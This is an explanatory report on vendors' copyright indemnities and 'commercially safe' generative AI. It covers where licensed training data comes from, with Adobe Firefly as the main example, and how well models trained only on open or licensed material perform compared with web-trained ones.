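# Licensed training data and customer indemnities as a safety strategy for commercial AI

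## What is a "commercially safe" AI model, and why did companies begin selling one?

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or computer code in response to a written request. Developers train a model by adjusting it step by step on a very large collection of existing works until it can produce similar material. Some vendors market these models to businesses as "commercially safe." The phrase has no fixed legal meaning, but it implies that customers can use the model's output in business with little legal risk. Vendors usually support the claim by stating that they own the training data or have permission to use it. They often add an indemnity, a contractual promise to defend the customer against certain legal claims and pay the resulting costs.

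Business buyers had reason to want a commercially safe model. Suppose a food company asks an image generator for a picture of a smiling farmer and prints it on a million boxes. The company doesn't know which works the developer used for training, and it can't compare the picture with every existing photograph. If the picture closely resembles one of them, the photographer can sue the food company, which may also have to pulp the boxes.

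Fears of this kind kept some firms away from the technology in 2023. The design magazine Creative Bloq (2023) reported that many big companies were holding off because the law was unclear, and that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had banned AI-generated content in 2022. According to the law firm WSGR, Valve, which runs the largest online shop for computer games, told a developer that it could not ship a game containing AI-made art while the legal ownership of such art was unclear.

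### The copyright law behind the worry

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new versions of it. A licence is the owner's permission to do some of these things on stated terms. Disputes over generative AI involve two kinds of claim. In a training claim, the owner argues that copying works to train a model infringed copyright, and normally sues the developer, who did the copying. In an output claim, the owner argues that something the model produced infringes a right, and a customer who published the output can also be a defendant. Either claim can arise without the other. A developer with a licence for every photograph in its collection may still sell a model that draws someone else's cartoon character, and a model trained on unlicensed web pages may write a product description that doesn't resemble any particular work.

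Training claims can also affect customers indirectly. A court can order an infringer to stop, so a developer that lost such a case might have to withdraw its model. Zuva, a legal-technology company, warned customers that they might then need replacement software or a way out of their contracts.

Good faith is a weak defence to a copyright claim. A plaintiff in the United States has to show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of protected expression, and the law firm Foley Hoag notes that the defendant's intent is not part of that test. The firm cites the US Postal Service, which licensed a photograph of a Statue of Liberty replica and was still sued by the replica's sculptor, Robert Davidson. The legal scholar Reese adds that since 1909 innocence has at most reduced the penalty, and only in some cases.

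The size of the penalty explains much of the anxiety. A copyright owner who wins may choose statutory damages, a sum that the court sets within a fixed range, instead of proving an actual loss. Section 504 of the US Copyright Act, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, has the amounts:

| Finding by the court | Damages per infringed work |
|---|---|
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 |
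| Wilful infringement | up to $150,000 |
| Infringer did not know and had no reason to know | as little as $200 |

Damages are counted per work infringed, not per copy printed. An advertising campaign that infringed ten photographs would expose the advertiser to between $7,500 and $300,000, or up to $1.5 million if the court found wilfulness. Most awards are toward the low end, though courts use the whole range. Samuelson and Wheatland, who study copyright damages, call the United States an outlier for letting plaintiffs choose such awards, and complain that the statute gives judges little guidance on what amount to award. They also note that a federal appeals court has held that constructive knowledge, meaning that the infringer should have known, is enough for wilfulness. The court may also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. For a customer with one doubtful image, the legal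 bill could easily exceed the damages, so a promise to take over the defence has value even when the likely award is small.

The same arithmetic produces very large figures in claims over training, because a training collection can hold millions of works. O'Brien (2023), in *Getty Images’ up to $1.8 trillion lawsuit about AI plagiarism*, described Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. At $150,000 per work, $1.8 trillion corresponds to 12 million works. A claim against a customer over a model's output would more often involve only a few works.

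A developer facing a training claim in the United States will usually plead fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- They consider the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the original.
- They consider the nature of the copied work, since there is more room to copy from factual works than from imaginative ones.
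- They consider how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
- They consider the effect of the use on the market for the work.

Whether training passes this test was unsettled when companies began making these promises to customers. Two years later, after the U.S. Copyright Office had issued a long report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Part 3, Jones Day's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) described the question as still hotly contested. The Office left liability for infringing outputs, the risk that falls most directly on customers, to a later part.

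### How vendors came to promise protection

Software vendors have long indemnified their customers. If a rival sues a customer for using a program that allegedly infringes its rights, the vendor commonly takes over the case, on the reasoning that the vendor probably caused the problem and is best placed to answer it. In early 2023 most sellers of generative AI did not follow this custom. Zuva compared the public terms of thirteen products, including its own, in April and May of that year. Nine sets of terms, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Stability AI, required the user to indemnify the vendor but not the reverse. Under such terms, if a photographer sued the vendor over a picture a user had requested, the user could end up paying the vendor's costs.

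The terms also limited what a user could recover. OpenAI's liability cap, the most it agreed to pay under the contract, was the previous twelve months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, less than the ordinary statutory minimum for one work. Zuva suspected that large customers had negotiated better terms in private. Cohere's public terms, which dated from April 2022, already indemnified users against intellectual property claims, but most of its competitors had not offered this before 2023.

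WSGR gives three reasons for their reluctance. First, developers had trained most tools on data scraped (copied automatically) from the web, and content owners were already suing over it. Second, users influence the output and can directly request infringing material. Third, people use general-purpose tools in ways their makers did not foresee.

The first of these reasons mattered less to companies that sold pictures. A stock library gathers photographs, illustrations and video from many photographers and artists and sells customers licences to use them, usually with some legal protection. It already had a large collection and contracts with the people who made it. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, owns such a library, Adobe Stock. In March 2023 it released a trial version of an image generator called Firefly, and on June 8 Adobe (2023) announced a version for large organisations, "designed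 to be commercially safe". It had trained the first model on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Customers would have the "opportunity to obtain an IP indemnity" for the output of "certain" Firefly features. Adobe told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that this would resemble a protection it already offered. An Adobe executive spoke at the time of "full indemnification", but Creative Bloq noticed that the terms were narrower and that the protection might cost extra.

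Creative Bloq called this the first promise of its kind, but Shutterstock (2023), another stock library, said it had already indemnified an AI image for a technology company in May. It said so on July 6, when it opened an indemnity to all its enterprise customers. Its staff would review each image on request before the protection applied. The generator ran on OpenAI's DALL·E, and Shutterstock said only that the training data was "ethically-sourced" and included material from its own library.

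The next promise came from Microsoft, which sold a different sort of model. On September 7, its president and its chief legal officer, Smith and Nowbar (2023), announced the promise in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*. If commercial customers were sued for copyright infringement over Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants or their output, the company would defend them and pay any judgment or settlement. The commitment applied from October 1 (Microsoft, 2023) and required customers to keep the built-in filters on and not to infringe intentionally. Smith and Nowbar reasoned that Microsoft charges for the product and should take responsibility for the problems it causes, that Microsoft should answer authors' complaints, and that its filters make infringing output less likely. They presented the promise as an extension of roughly two decades of defending customers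 against patent claims. Their reasoning did not depend on Microsoft having licensed the training data.

Adobe and Getty Images followed within the month. At Firefly's commercial release in September, Adobe (2023) offered the indemnity for "most" Firefly features, after offering it for "certain" features in June. On September 25 Getty Images (2023), which had banned AI images a year earlier, launched a "commercially safe" generator. It trained the tool only on its own creative library, promised to pay contributors whose work went into the training set, and gave customers its standard licence with an uncapped indemnity.

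After that, the large AI developers moved quickly. On October 12, 2023, two Google Cloud executives set out separate indemnities for the two kinds of claim in *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023). One covers allegations that Google's use of training data infringed someone's rights, though Suggs and Venables conceded that this was "actually not a new protection" but a clarification of existing terms. The other covers the output of listed products, provided the customer was not trying to infringe. The promise was still in place on April 22, 2026, when Google Cloud (2026) revised its list of covered services, which includes its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models.

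OpenAI introduced its indemnity, Copyright Shield, on November 6, 2023, for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers building on its models (OpenAI, 2023, *New models and developer products announced at DevDay*). On November 15 Microsoft widened its commitment to customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Anthropic rewrote its commercial terms so that from January 1, 2024 it would defend customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its Claude models or the models' outputs; the law firm Proskauer dates the announcement to December 19, 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from requiring an indemnity from customers to giving them one in about eight months. Proskauer already described such protection as standard for certain customers, though generally not for users of the free versions.

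Microsoft, Google and Getty Images attributed the reversal to customers' concerns, though they have an interest in saying so. Their competitors' actions support the account. While the training lawsuits were unresolved, OpenAI and Anthropic took on a risk that their own contracts had recently put on users, and each offer made it harder for the remaining vendors to refuse. The cost to the vendors is harder to judge. Creative Bloq noted that Adobe had not disclosed how much it had set aside for claims.

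Buyers are still worried about infringement. In a White & Case (2026) survey of life-sciences companies, published in January, 31% were very concerned about liability for intellectual property infringement through AI, 51% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not concerned at all. The "very concerned" share ranged from 20% to 46% across world regions. Life sciences is a cautious industry, and there is no matching figure from before the indemnities, so the survey cannot show whether they reduced concern. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) has a broader sample of about 500 organisations. Its respondents most often rated inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) as highly relevant risks. Intellectual property ranked lower, but it and personal privacy had especially wide gaps between the share of firms that saw the risk and the share that were acting on it. The survey does not separate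 firms that may be relying on their vendor's promise from those that may not have got round to the problem.

### Two strategies and one phrase

By early 2024 customers could choose between two strategies. Adobe and Getty Images sell licensed models, which their developers say were trained only on owned, licensed or public-domain material, and add an indemnity. They aim to make claims rare and weak, and to pay for any that remain. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer indemnities, but for web-trained models, which developers train largely on material copied from the web without individual permission. These companies leave the courts to decide whether this training is legal, use filters to limit claims over outputs, and bear the cost if they are wrong.

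The line between licensed and web-trained models is less clear than the marketing suggests. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, told the Copyright Office that its archive supplied 82% of the raw text used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. But developers of web-trained models also buy licences, and by mid-2023 Shutterstock counted OpenAI and Meta among its partners. Shutterstock's own generator doesn't fit well into either category.

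A customer who reads only the indemnity may not be able to tell which kind of model it is buying, since both sorts of vendor promise to defend and to pay. The phrase "commercially safe" is supposed to mark the difference. Adobe, which did the most to popularise the phrase, defines "designed to be commercially safe" in its *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024) as "taking a thoughtful approach" to developing Firefly, in line with its own ethics principles and in a manner "designed to reduce the risk of issues like copyright or brand infringement". It gives the licensed and public-domain training data as an example of that approach.

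This claim covers Adobe's method and intention, but not how often the model produces infringing work or how anyone outside the company could check. In June 2023 Adobe had made a stronger claim, that its stock images would "help ensure" that Firefly did not generate content based on other people's or brands' property. The indemnity is sold separately. Adobe says in the same document that "some customers" will be able to buy an entitlement that includes one. A business can therefore use a model that meets Adobe's definition of commercially safe without having an indemnity.

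## Where does licensed training data come from, and how clean is it?

Adobe trains Firefly mainly on images from Adobe Stock, its stock library, whose contributors keep the copyright and license their work to Adobe. The quality of the data therefore depends heavily on what contributors promise and what Adobe checks.

### From upload to training set

The photographer first accepts a contributor agreement. Under the version in effect from June 18, 2024 (Adobe, 2024), she gives Adobe a permanent, worldwide licence to copy and modify the picture for listed purposes. She also warrants (formally promises) that she owns the picture or holds the necessary rights, and that it doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. Because the fruit seller is recognisable, the photographer also needs a model release, signed by the seller, that permits the use of the seller's likeness.

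If any of these promises is false, the photographer must indemnify Adobe, which means covering claims against Adobe or its customers over the picture. Adobe can deduct the money from her earnings. Few photographers could pay for a serious copyright suit, so the clause probably does more to discourage careless uploads than to fund a defence.

A team of moderators then reviews the picture. Adobe tells contributors that moderators judge sharpness, commercial value, keyword accuracy, similarity to existing stock and intellectual property. They refuse pictures that lack the right releases. Adobe's *Intellectual property guidelines*, updated in June 2026, rule out logos, product packaging, characters, sculptures and graffiti, so the photographer would have to remove a branded drinks crate beside the stall. Moderators can't see who took the picture, and Adobe's published criteria don't require contributors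 to prove that they did, so Adobe relies largely on the photographer's word.

Adobe may use any picture in its library for training, and it confirmed in its September 2026 guidance for contributors that they cannot opt out. A photographer who objects can take her work down, but without 90 days' notice she may remove only 100 items or 10% of her portfolio, whichever is greater, in any 90-day period. Licences she granted before the removal remain in force, and deleting a file from the library does not change a model already trained on it.

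Adobe filters the material again before training, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5. Classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, scan all the visual content for child sexual abuse material and remove it. Adobe combines other classifiers with human review to enforce its policies on harmful content and content rights. It doesn't report how many images these filters reject or miss.

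### Do old contracts permit AI training?

Adobe's right to train on the fruit seller's picture rests on a clause in the contributor agreement that lets the company use works for purposes including "developing new features and services". The same phrase appears in the agreements of Adobe (2016) and Adobe (2018), years before Firefly. Adobe maintains that its existing terms permitted it to create and train the models.

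The wording gives Adobe a reasonable case, since an image generator is a new service, and the licence has no end date and allows Adobe to reproduce and modify the work. But the other listed purposes are operating the website and presenting, marketing, archiving and protecting the work. A contributor could fairly have taken "new features" to mean better search or a new way to preview photographs, rather than a product that makes substitutes for them. The 2016 version also limited this licence to the "sole purposes" listed.

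At least one contributor has challenged Adobe's use of his pictures for AI training. Gerald Carter runs Diversity Photos, an archive of nearly 12,000 pictures of people stock photography has tended to overlook, and he signed with Adobe in 2018. According to his account in PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026), he asked Adobe in June 2023 to remove the archive from Firefly's training data. Adobe replied that October that the 2018 agreement allowed the use. Carter took the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The arbitrator ruled for Adobe on every claim except negligence, which concerned Adobe's display of the pictures online without watermarks. Carter withdrew that claim because he couldn't afford to continue. Adobe has since asked a court to confirm the ruling, and Carter wants it overturned.

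The ruling favours Adobe, but it is weak evidence about how a court would read the clause. The account comes from the losing side (Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel), the two sides never exchanged documents, and an arbitrator's award doesn't normally bind courts in other people's disputes. Carter's own reading is also flawed, because he describes the clause as covering new features "to promote my work", but in the 2018 text developing new features is a separate purpose with no such limit.

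Adobe could have removed the doubt for later uploads by naming AI training in its contributor agreement. On June 12, 2024, the photographer ivank11134774 (2024) complained on Adobe's user forum, in *Firefly training on contributor images*, that his agreement didn't mention it. The version that took effect six days later doesn't mention it either. A library may have the right to sell a photograph but not to train on it. Any developer that relies on contracts from before generative AI faces the same question. Whether the contract is valid is a separate matter from what contributors receive and whether they consented in any fuller sense.

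### Four kinds of permission

Vendors often describe all their training data as "licensed", although they may be relying on several different kinds of permission.

| Kind of material | Who holds the copyright | Why the developer may use it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The developer | It needs nobody's permission | The contract that transferred the copyright may be faulty |
| Licensed | Someone else | The owner or an agent agreed by contract | The contract may not cover training, or the person who signed it may not own the work |
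| Openly licensed | Someone else | The owner offers a standard licence to everyone, often on conditions such as giving credit | The person who applied the licence may not own the work, and a model can't easily credit millions of authors |
| Public domain | Nobody | The copyright has expired or the owner has given it up | The label may be wrong, and copyright terms differ between countries |

Firefly draws on at least three of these. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. In its summary for Image Model 5, Adobe reported more than a billion images. It had licensed some from rights holders and obtained others in private datasets from unnamed suppliers. It also used Open Images, a public collection assembled by Google and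 two universities, and pictures from sites such as Flickr that were in the public domain or that their owners had dedicated to it. Adobe says that it found these pictures by searching selected sites, not by crawling the web.

This mixture is wider than some of Adobe's marketing suggests. In a datasheet for businesses, Adobe says it trained Firefly "solely" on licensed content and public-domain content whose copyright has expired. That is true of Open Images only if "licensed" includes free licences open to anyone. Pictures whose owners gave up their rights don't fit either description well, since their copyright has not expired.

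The licence labels in Open Images can also be wrong. Google Research's *Introducing the Open Images Dataset* warned users that Google made no promises about any image's licence status and that they should verify each one themselves. If someone posts another person's photograph under an open licence, the label doesn't give anyone permission to use it. Adobe doesn't say in its summary whether it checked each image.

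Outsiders know least about the private purchases. AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026) graded the summary C+ for transparency, about 72 points out of 100, but gave the section on private data sources only 17. Those scores measure disclosure, so a supplier that Adobe doesn't name may still have sold it clean images.

Commissioned material is easier to trace because the developer knows who made it and can write AI training into the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Is Bringing a Lawyer-Proof Artbot to Its OpenAI Showdown* (2024) described assignments that Adobe offered to selected photographers. One paid $60 for 1,000 photographs of bananas, or six cents each, and another paid $80 for hundreds of close-ups of mouths chewing food. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company also obtained newly filmed footage from production teams for Firefly Video Model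 2, released in August 2026.

### How unclean material gets in

A contributor may upload work that belongs to someone else. Adobe's guidelines forbid uploading other artists' work, even when it is available as a free download. If the uploader has no rights in a photograph, the contributor agreement gives Adobe none, whatever the uploader promised. Adobe would have a claim against the uploader, but its good faith would do little to protect it from a claim by the real photographer.

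A contributor can also own a picture without owning the rights to everything in it. The fruit seller has rights in her likeness, and a painter may own the rights to a mural behind her. The US Postal Service's dispute over the Statue of Liberty replica involved this problem. Releases and moderation reduce the risk, but a moderator has to recognise the mural or the building first. Adobe publishes a list of restricted subjects and warns contributors that it is incomplete.

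The training data that has embarrassed Adobe most is images generated by other companies' AI models. On April 12, 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on such images while promoting it as safer than generators like Midjourney, which had learned from pictures scraped from the web. AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training data, and some came from Midjourney itself, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. They entered through Adobe Stock, which accepted AI-generated work. Contributors had to label it but didn't have to name the generator, MarketBeat (2024) reported.

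Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reproduced Adobe's reply that AI images were "a very small subset" of submissions. Adobe said it rigorously moderated every submission to keep out other people's intellectual property, recognisable characters, logos and references to artists' names. There was some reason to doubt that artists' names were kept out. A critic quoted by Creative Bloq said that many of the AI images had artists' names in their metadata, including those of artists who were suing Stability AI.

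The main complaint was about provenance, the record of where training data came from, and even perfect moderation would not have answered it. A moderator can confirm that a generated landscape contains no logo, but can't trace it back to the scraped photographs used to train Midjourney. A small part of Firefly's training therefore came from a web-trained model, and indirectly from the kind of material that Adobe had told customers it avoided. The contributor's rights are also uncertain, because US copyright protects only human authorship and a person who typed a short prompt may have no copyright in the result to license.

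Training Firefly on Midjourney images probably put customers in little legal danger. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor whose comments appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), thought that training on AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but that it did undermine the idea that Firefly was unique among its competitors. An image with nothing recognisable in it gives other artists little to sue over, and a model trained on it is unlikely to learn a protected work from it. The Decoder pointed out that Midjourney's terms forbid using its images to train AI models, though it is unclear whether the ban applies to Adobe or only to users who accepted the terms. Adobe's legal FAQ has a similar rule for Firefly's output.

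Adobe then tightened its checks but kept AI images in the library. By September 2024 it had added classifiers to catch artists' names and a button for reporting problems, and had removed or reclassified more than 100,000 items, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024). That is less than a tenth of one percent of a library of hundreds of millions, but the figure counts only what Adobe found and includes items that were merely mislabelled. Since then Adobe has told contributors that they must check whether their AI tool's licence lets them submit the images.

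Adobe still trains on these images. The bonus it paid contributors in September 2026 covered AI-generated content that it had considered for training up to June 2 of that year. The current share is unknown because the EU form covers only synthetic data that the provider made or commissioned, not AI images from contributors. Video Model 2 may have opened another route. Adobe reports that some of the model's synthetic data was edited images from vendors' own models, but it doesn't name those models or say how the vendors trained them.

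### Other licensed models

Getty Images closed two of these routes when it built its generator in 2023. It had already banned AI art, and it trained the model on only part of its 477 million items, Tech Brew (2023) reported. It used the "creative" library of advertising and marketing images and left out editorial pictures, which AIwire (2025) describes as covering celebrities, politics and current events. Digiday's *Getty Images gets into the generative AI race* reported that the company did this to avoid deepfakes. The approach doesn't depend entirely on filters that users might get around, but testing is needed to show whether clean data produces clean output.

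Getty's description of its data has become less specific since then. An earlier version of Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery* said the company had trained the model exclusively on its own creative library. The current page says "licensed visuals, including our creative library", which could include pictures from other suppliers. The generator's model card lists a "Fibo dataset" whose captions were written by another company's vision-language model. Getty Images may hold a licence for every picture in that dataset, but the model that wrote the captions may have been trained on data from the web.

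Shutterstock seems to have treated training as a separate use in at least one early case. Carter told PetaPixel that in 2021 he returned a five-figure payment from Shutterstock, which wanted to train a model on his archive. But Shutterstock's 2023 generator ran on DALL·E, so Shutterstock's contracts with contributors covered only part of that model's training data.

Developers without their own content library have to license someone else's. Bria, an Israeli company that sells image models to businesses, licenses pictures from stock agencies, including Getty Images. Moonvalley says it trained its video model, Marey, only on footage it had licensed. In music, Stability AI trained Stable Audio 2.0 on more than 800,000 audio files from the AudioSparx library and let the library's artists opt out. All three buyers depend on contracts between their suppliers and the original creators. If a musician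 uploaded a recording that belonged to someone else, AudioSparx could not have given Stability AI a valid licence for it.

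## How good are models trained only on licensed or open material?

Developers often defend training on web data by arguing that nothing else would work. *Dream machine* (2026), an account of the creative economy, describes AI companies arguing for two years that they "cannot practically" train on licensed data at the scale they need. In a letter to the White House quoted in *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025), OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Bommarito and colleagues doubted that paying creators fairly would slow the industry much, given how much money investors and governments are putting into it.

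Models trained only on permitted material could be worse because that material is lower in quality than web material, or because there isn't enough of it. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training models on openly licensed and public-domain works. These models are imperfect substitutes for commercial licensed models, since a company can pay for material that open collections lack. But outsiders can inspect the models' training data and repeat the tests, which they generally can't do with Adobe Firefly.

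### Images

The best-documented image experiment is now old. In *CommonCanvas* (2024), Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues trained a family of image generators on Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences, a standard set of open licences. They compared the results with Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model trained on images from LAION-2B, a list of roughly two billion web images.

Gokaslan and colleagues had about 67 million suitably licensed pictures, only 26 million of which allowed commercial use. To find out whether that was enough, they retrained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random subsets of the web collection. Automated quality scores held steady from 1.1 billion images down to 10 million and fell only at 1 million. They suspected that the model was too small to benefit from more data. If so, the result may not carry over to larger, more recent generators.

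They then showed people a prompt with two pictures, one from each model, and asked which was better. A preference rate of 50% would mean a tie.

| CommonCanvas model | Training images | How often people preferred it to Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial licences only | 26 million | 37% |
| Small, all suitable licences | 67 million | 38% |
| Large, all suitable licences | 67 million | No statistically significant difference |

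The large model caught up partly because its main network has 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about 865 million in Stable Diffusion 2. It was also trained on about 40 million pictures whose licences rule out commercial use. Those pictures barely helped the small model, so a large model trained only on pictures licensed for commercial use might have done about as well, but the published comparison didn't include one.

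The CommonCanvas models were weaker on faces, general photography and paintings. Their training images were about a decade old. The small model was worse than Stable Diffusion 2 at drawing particular famous people, though some advertisers might not mind that.

Captions were another problem. An image generator learns from pictures paired with descriptions, but only about 31% of the pictures came with any text, and much of that text was useless. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation that includes the CommonCanvas work, lists the most common captions, including "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA" on nearly 185,000 pictures and "SONY DSC" on about 123,000. The team therefore used another model, BLIP-2, to caption every picture, which took about 1,120 hours of computing on one type of AI chip.

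Later open collections have been stricter about licences but not larger. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) describes a set of 12.4 million public-domain images, also with machine-written captions. The images came from Wikimedia Commons, cultural heritage organisations and iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. A model trained on them would probably draw wildlife better than consumer products such as sports shoes.

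Adobe doesn't have this shortage. It trained Firefly Image Model 5 on more than a billion images, roughly as many as Gokaslan's team could still download from the LAION list. Stock contributors also supply keywords, and they photograph the offices, meals and families that advertisers want.

### Text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, court decisions and old books. They used it to train two language models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion.

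The table compares the smaller run with two web-trained models. Llama 1, from Meta, has the same number of parameters as that run and trained on about the same amount of text. Qwen3 8B, a newer model from Alibaba, is similar in size but trained on 36 trillion tokens. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
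| Short programs, solved within ten attempts (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |

The larger Comma run, trained on open text, averaged 57.4, between two models of equal size and training budget (Llama 2 at 55.8 and an early DeepSeek model at 58.8). This supports Kandpal and colleagues' conclusion that open text can produce models comparable to those trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

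But comparing models at a matched budget removes the web's main advantage, its size. After filtering, the Common Pile came to about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, about one-eightieth of what Qwen3 was trained on. Even the smaller Comma run repeated many of its best sources six times, and the larger run repeated some up to 16 times. Qwen3's lead of nearly 17 points also reflects more computing and probably better methods, so the licences don't account for all of it.

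The text also covers subjects unevenly. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered collection. Most of the older books date from before 1929, because later ones are generally still in copyright in the United States. The dedicated news collection is about 0.3 gigabytes out of more than 1,800. The team reduced the share of patents in training and gave research papers and question-and-answer sites more weight. Comma's scores fit that mixture, as it did well on exams and code and badly on everyday situations. Few people put an open licence on a blog post about a hobby, and Kandpal and colleagues note that the collection has little from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports.

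Stricter licensing rules seem to make models worse. The KL3M collection from Bommarito and colleagues has more than 132 million documents from 16 sources, including a ready-made training set of about 580 billion tokens. They left out Wikipedia, whose licence requires credit and the same licence on adapted versions, because the foundation that runs it had told them that a general notice to customers would not comply. What remained was almost all government documents, according to Kandpal and colleagues. They trained identical small models on several collections, and the average scores were 36.2 for KL3M, 37.6 for an open collection called Common Corpus, 40.8 for Comma's training mixture and 43.7 for FineWeb, a filtered web collection. However, the test came from a rival project and measured general knowledge and common sense, not the legal work KL3M was originally meant for.

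Languages other than English have less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a third of the size of the filtered Common Pile. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but demand for data has also been growing among developers who train on web text.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, ran a larger comparison. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on 300 billion tokens from each of nine collections and averaged the results of 11 tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational value, scored 0.57, compared with 0.50 for Comma's mixture and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus. Models trained on either open collection scored lower than those trained on any carefully filtered web collection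 at all four model sizes, and the gaps between collections generally widened as the models grew. This suggests that scale alone may not close the gap, although 1.7 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards.

### Learning from a stronger model

MixtureVitae, a mostly open collection from Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), nearly closed the gap in that comparison, scoring 0.56. Its 211 billion tokens combine openly licensed text, government works, some sources that the team judged to be low-risk, and a large amount of synthetic text, written by other models. Much of the synthetic text consists of instructions and worked problems.

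The synthetic data made a large difference in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53%, the one trained on Comma's mixture solved 6%, and those trained on web collections solved 2% or 3%. In smaller training runs by Nguyen and colleagues, removing the instruction and mathematics material lowered the MixtureVitae model's score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text lowered it only to 41%.

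Nezhurina and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MixtureVitae, found that its overall average came close to FineWeb-Edu's almost entirely because of two tests that reward instruction-like training. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The stronger model learns from the web and then writes questions, explanations and solutions. A smaller model trains on that writing and picks up some of the same skills without processing the original pages. This gets around a shortage of open text, but it may also bring back what the open collection was meant to exclude.

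Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep unlicensed work from entering MixtureVitae through synthetic text. They accepted such text only from models with permissive licences, prompted with permissively licensed or public-domain material. But a model's licence covers what users may do with the model, not whether its developer had permission to use the training data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text for roughly this reason, noting that it is unsettled whether a developer can put an open licence on the output of a model that learned from unlicensed work. MixtureVitae doesn't meet their standard.

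CommonCanvas has a milder version of the problem, because its captions came from BLIP-2, which had learned from 400 million web images. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that a caption passes on very little of an image. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", which leaves out most of what makes Snoopy recognisable. Text distillation lacks this limit, since the smaller model trains on the stronger model's full sentences.

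Excluded text can also get in by accident. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers barred leading commercial models from writing the replies it learned from. An audit still found text from such models in the data, because two public Tamil datasets already contained it when the developers adopted them. One of these datasets was listed under a licence that permits commercial use, but the English data it was based on was for non-commercial use only. A company that relied on the listing would have been wrong about both the source of the data and its licence terms.

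Distillation also seems to teach methods better than facts. *Mimir* (2026) presents two English and Danish models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained without a broad web collection. Its developers report strong reasoning but limited factual knowledge. Their "permissible" data goes beyond licensed material to include works that a European copyright exception lets research institutions copy without permission.

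### The gap now, and what customers choose

In mid-2025, Comma performed about as well as web-trained models of the same size from 2023. Open-text language models were therefore about two years behind at equal size, and further behind the much larger models that companies sell. There is little sign that they have caught up. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on the Common Pile, was the best open model of its size but trailed the Comma models and the models labelled "risky". A company with a large budget for licences could fill some of the gaps in open text, but it is unproven that it could fill enough of them, so the developers' claim remains plausible for the most capable language models.

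A business that adapts an existing model to a narrow job can lose little accuracy by training only on permissively licensed material. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared training on all 2,657 available articles with training on the 1,431 that had permissive licences, and accuracy was about 1.2 percentage points lower with the smaller set. The filter applied only to the added articles, not to the data used to train the underlying model.

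The gap is probably smallest for images. The open models came close to a web-trained model with a small fraction of its data, and the stock libraries have far more pictures than Gokaslan's team did. This is an inference from an old baseline, because few public tests compare current licensed generators with the best web-trained ones. There is even less evidence for video and music. *Dream machine* lists licensed products in both, including Moonvalley's Marey and a music tool called AIODE. These products show that developers can build and sell such models, but not that the results are as good as those of web-trained models.

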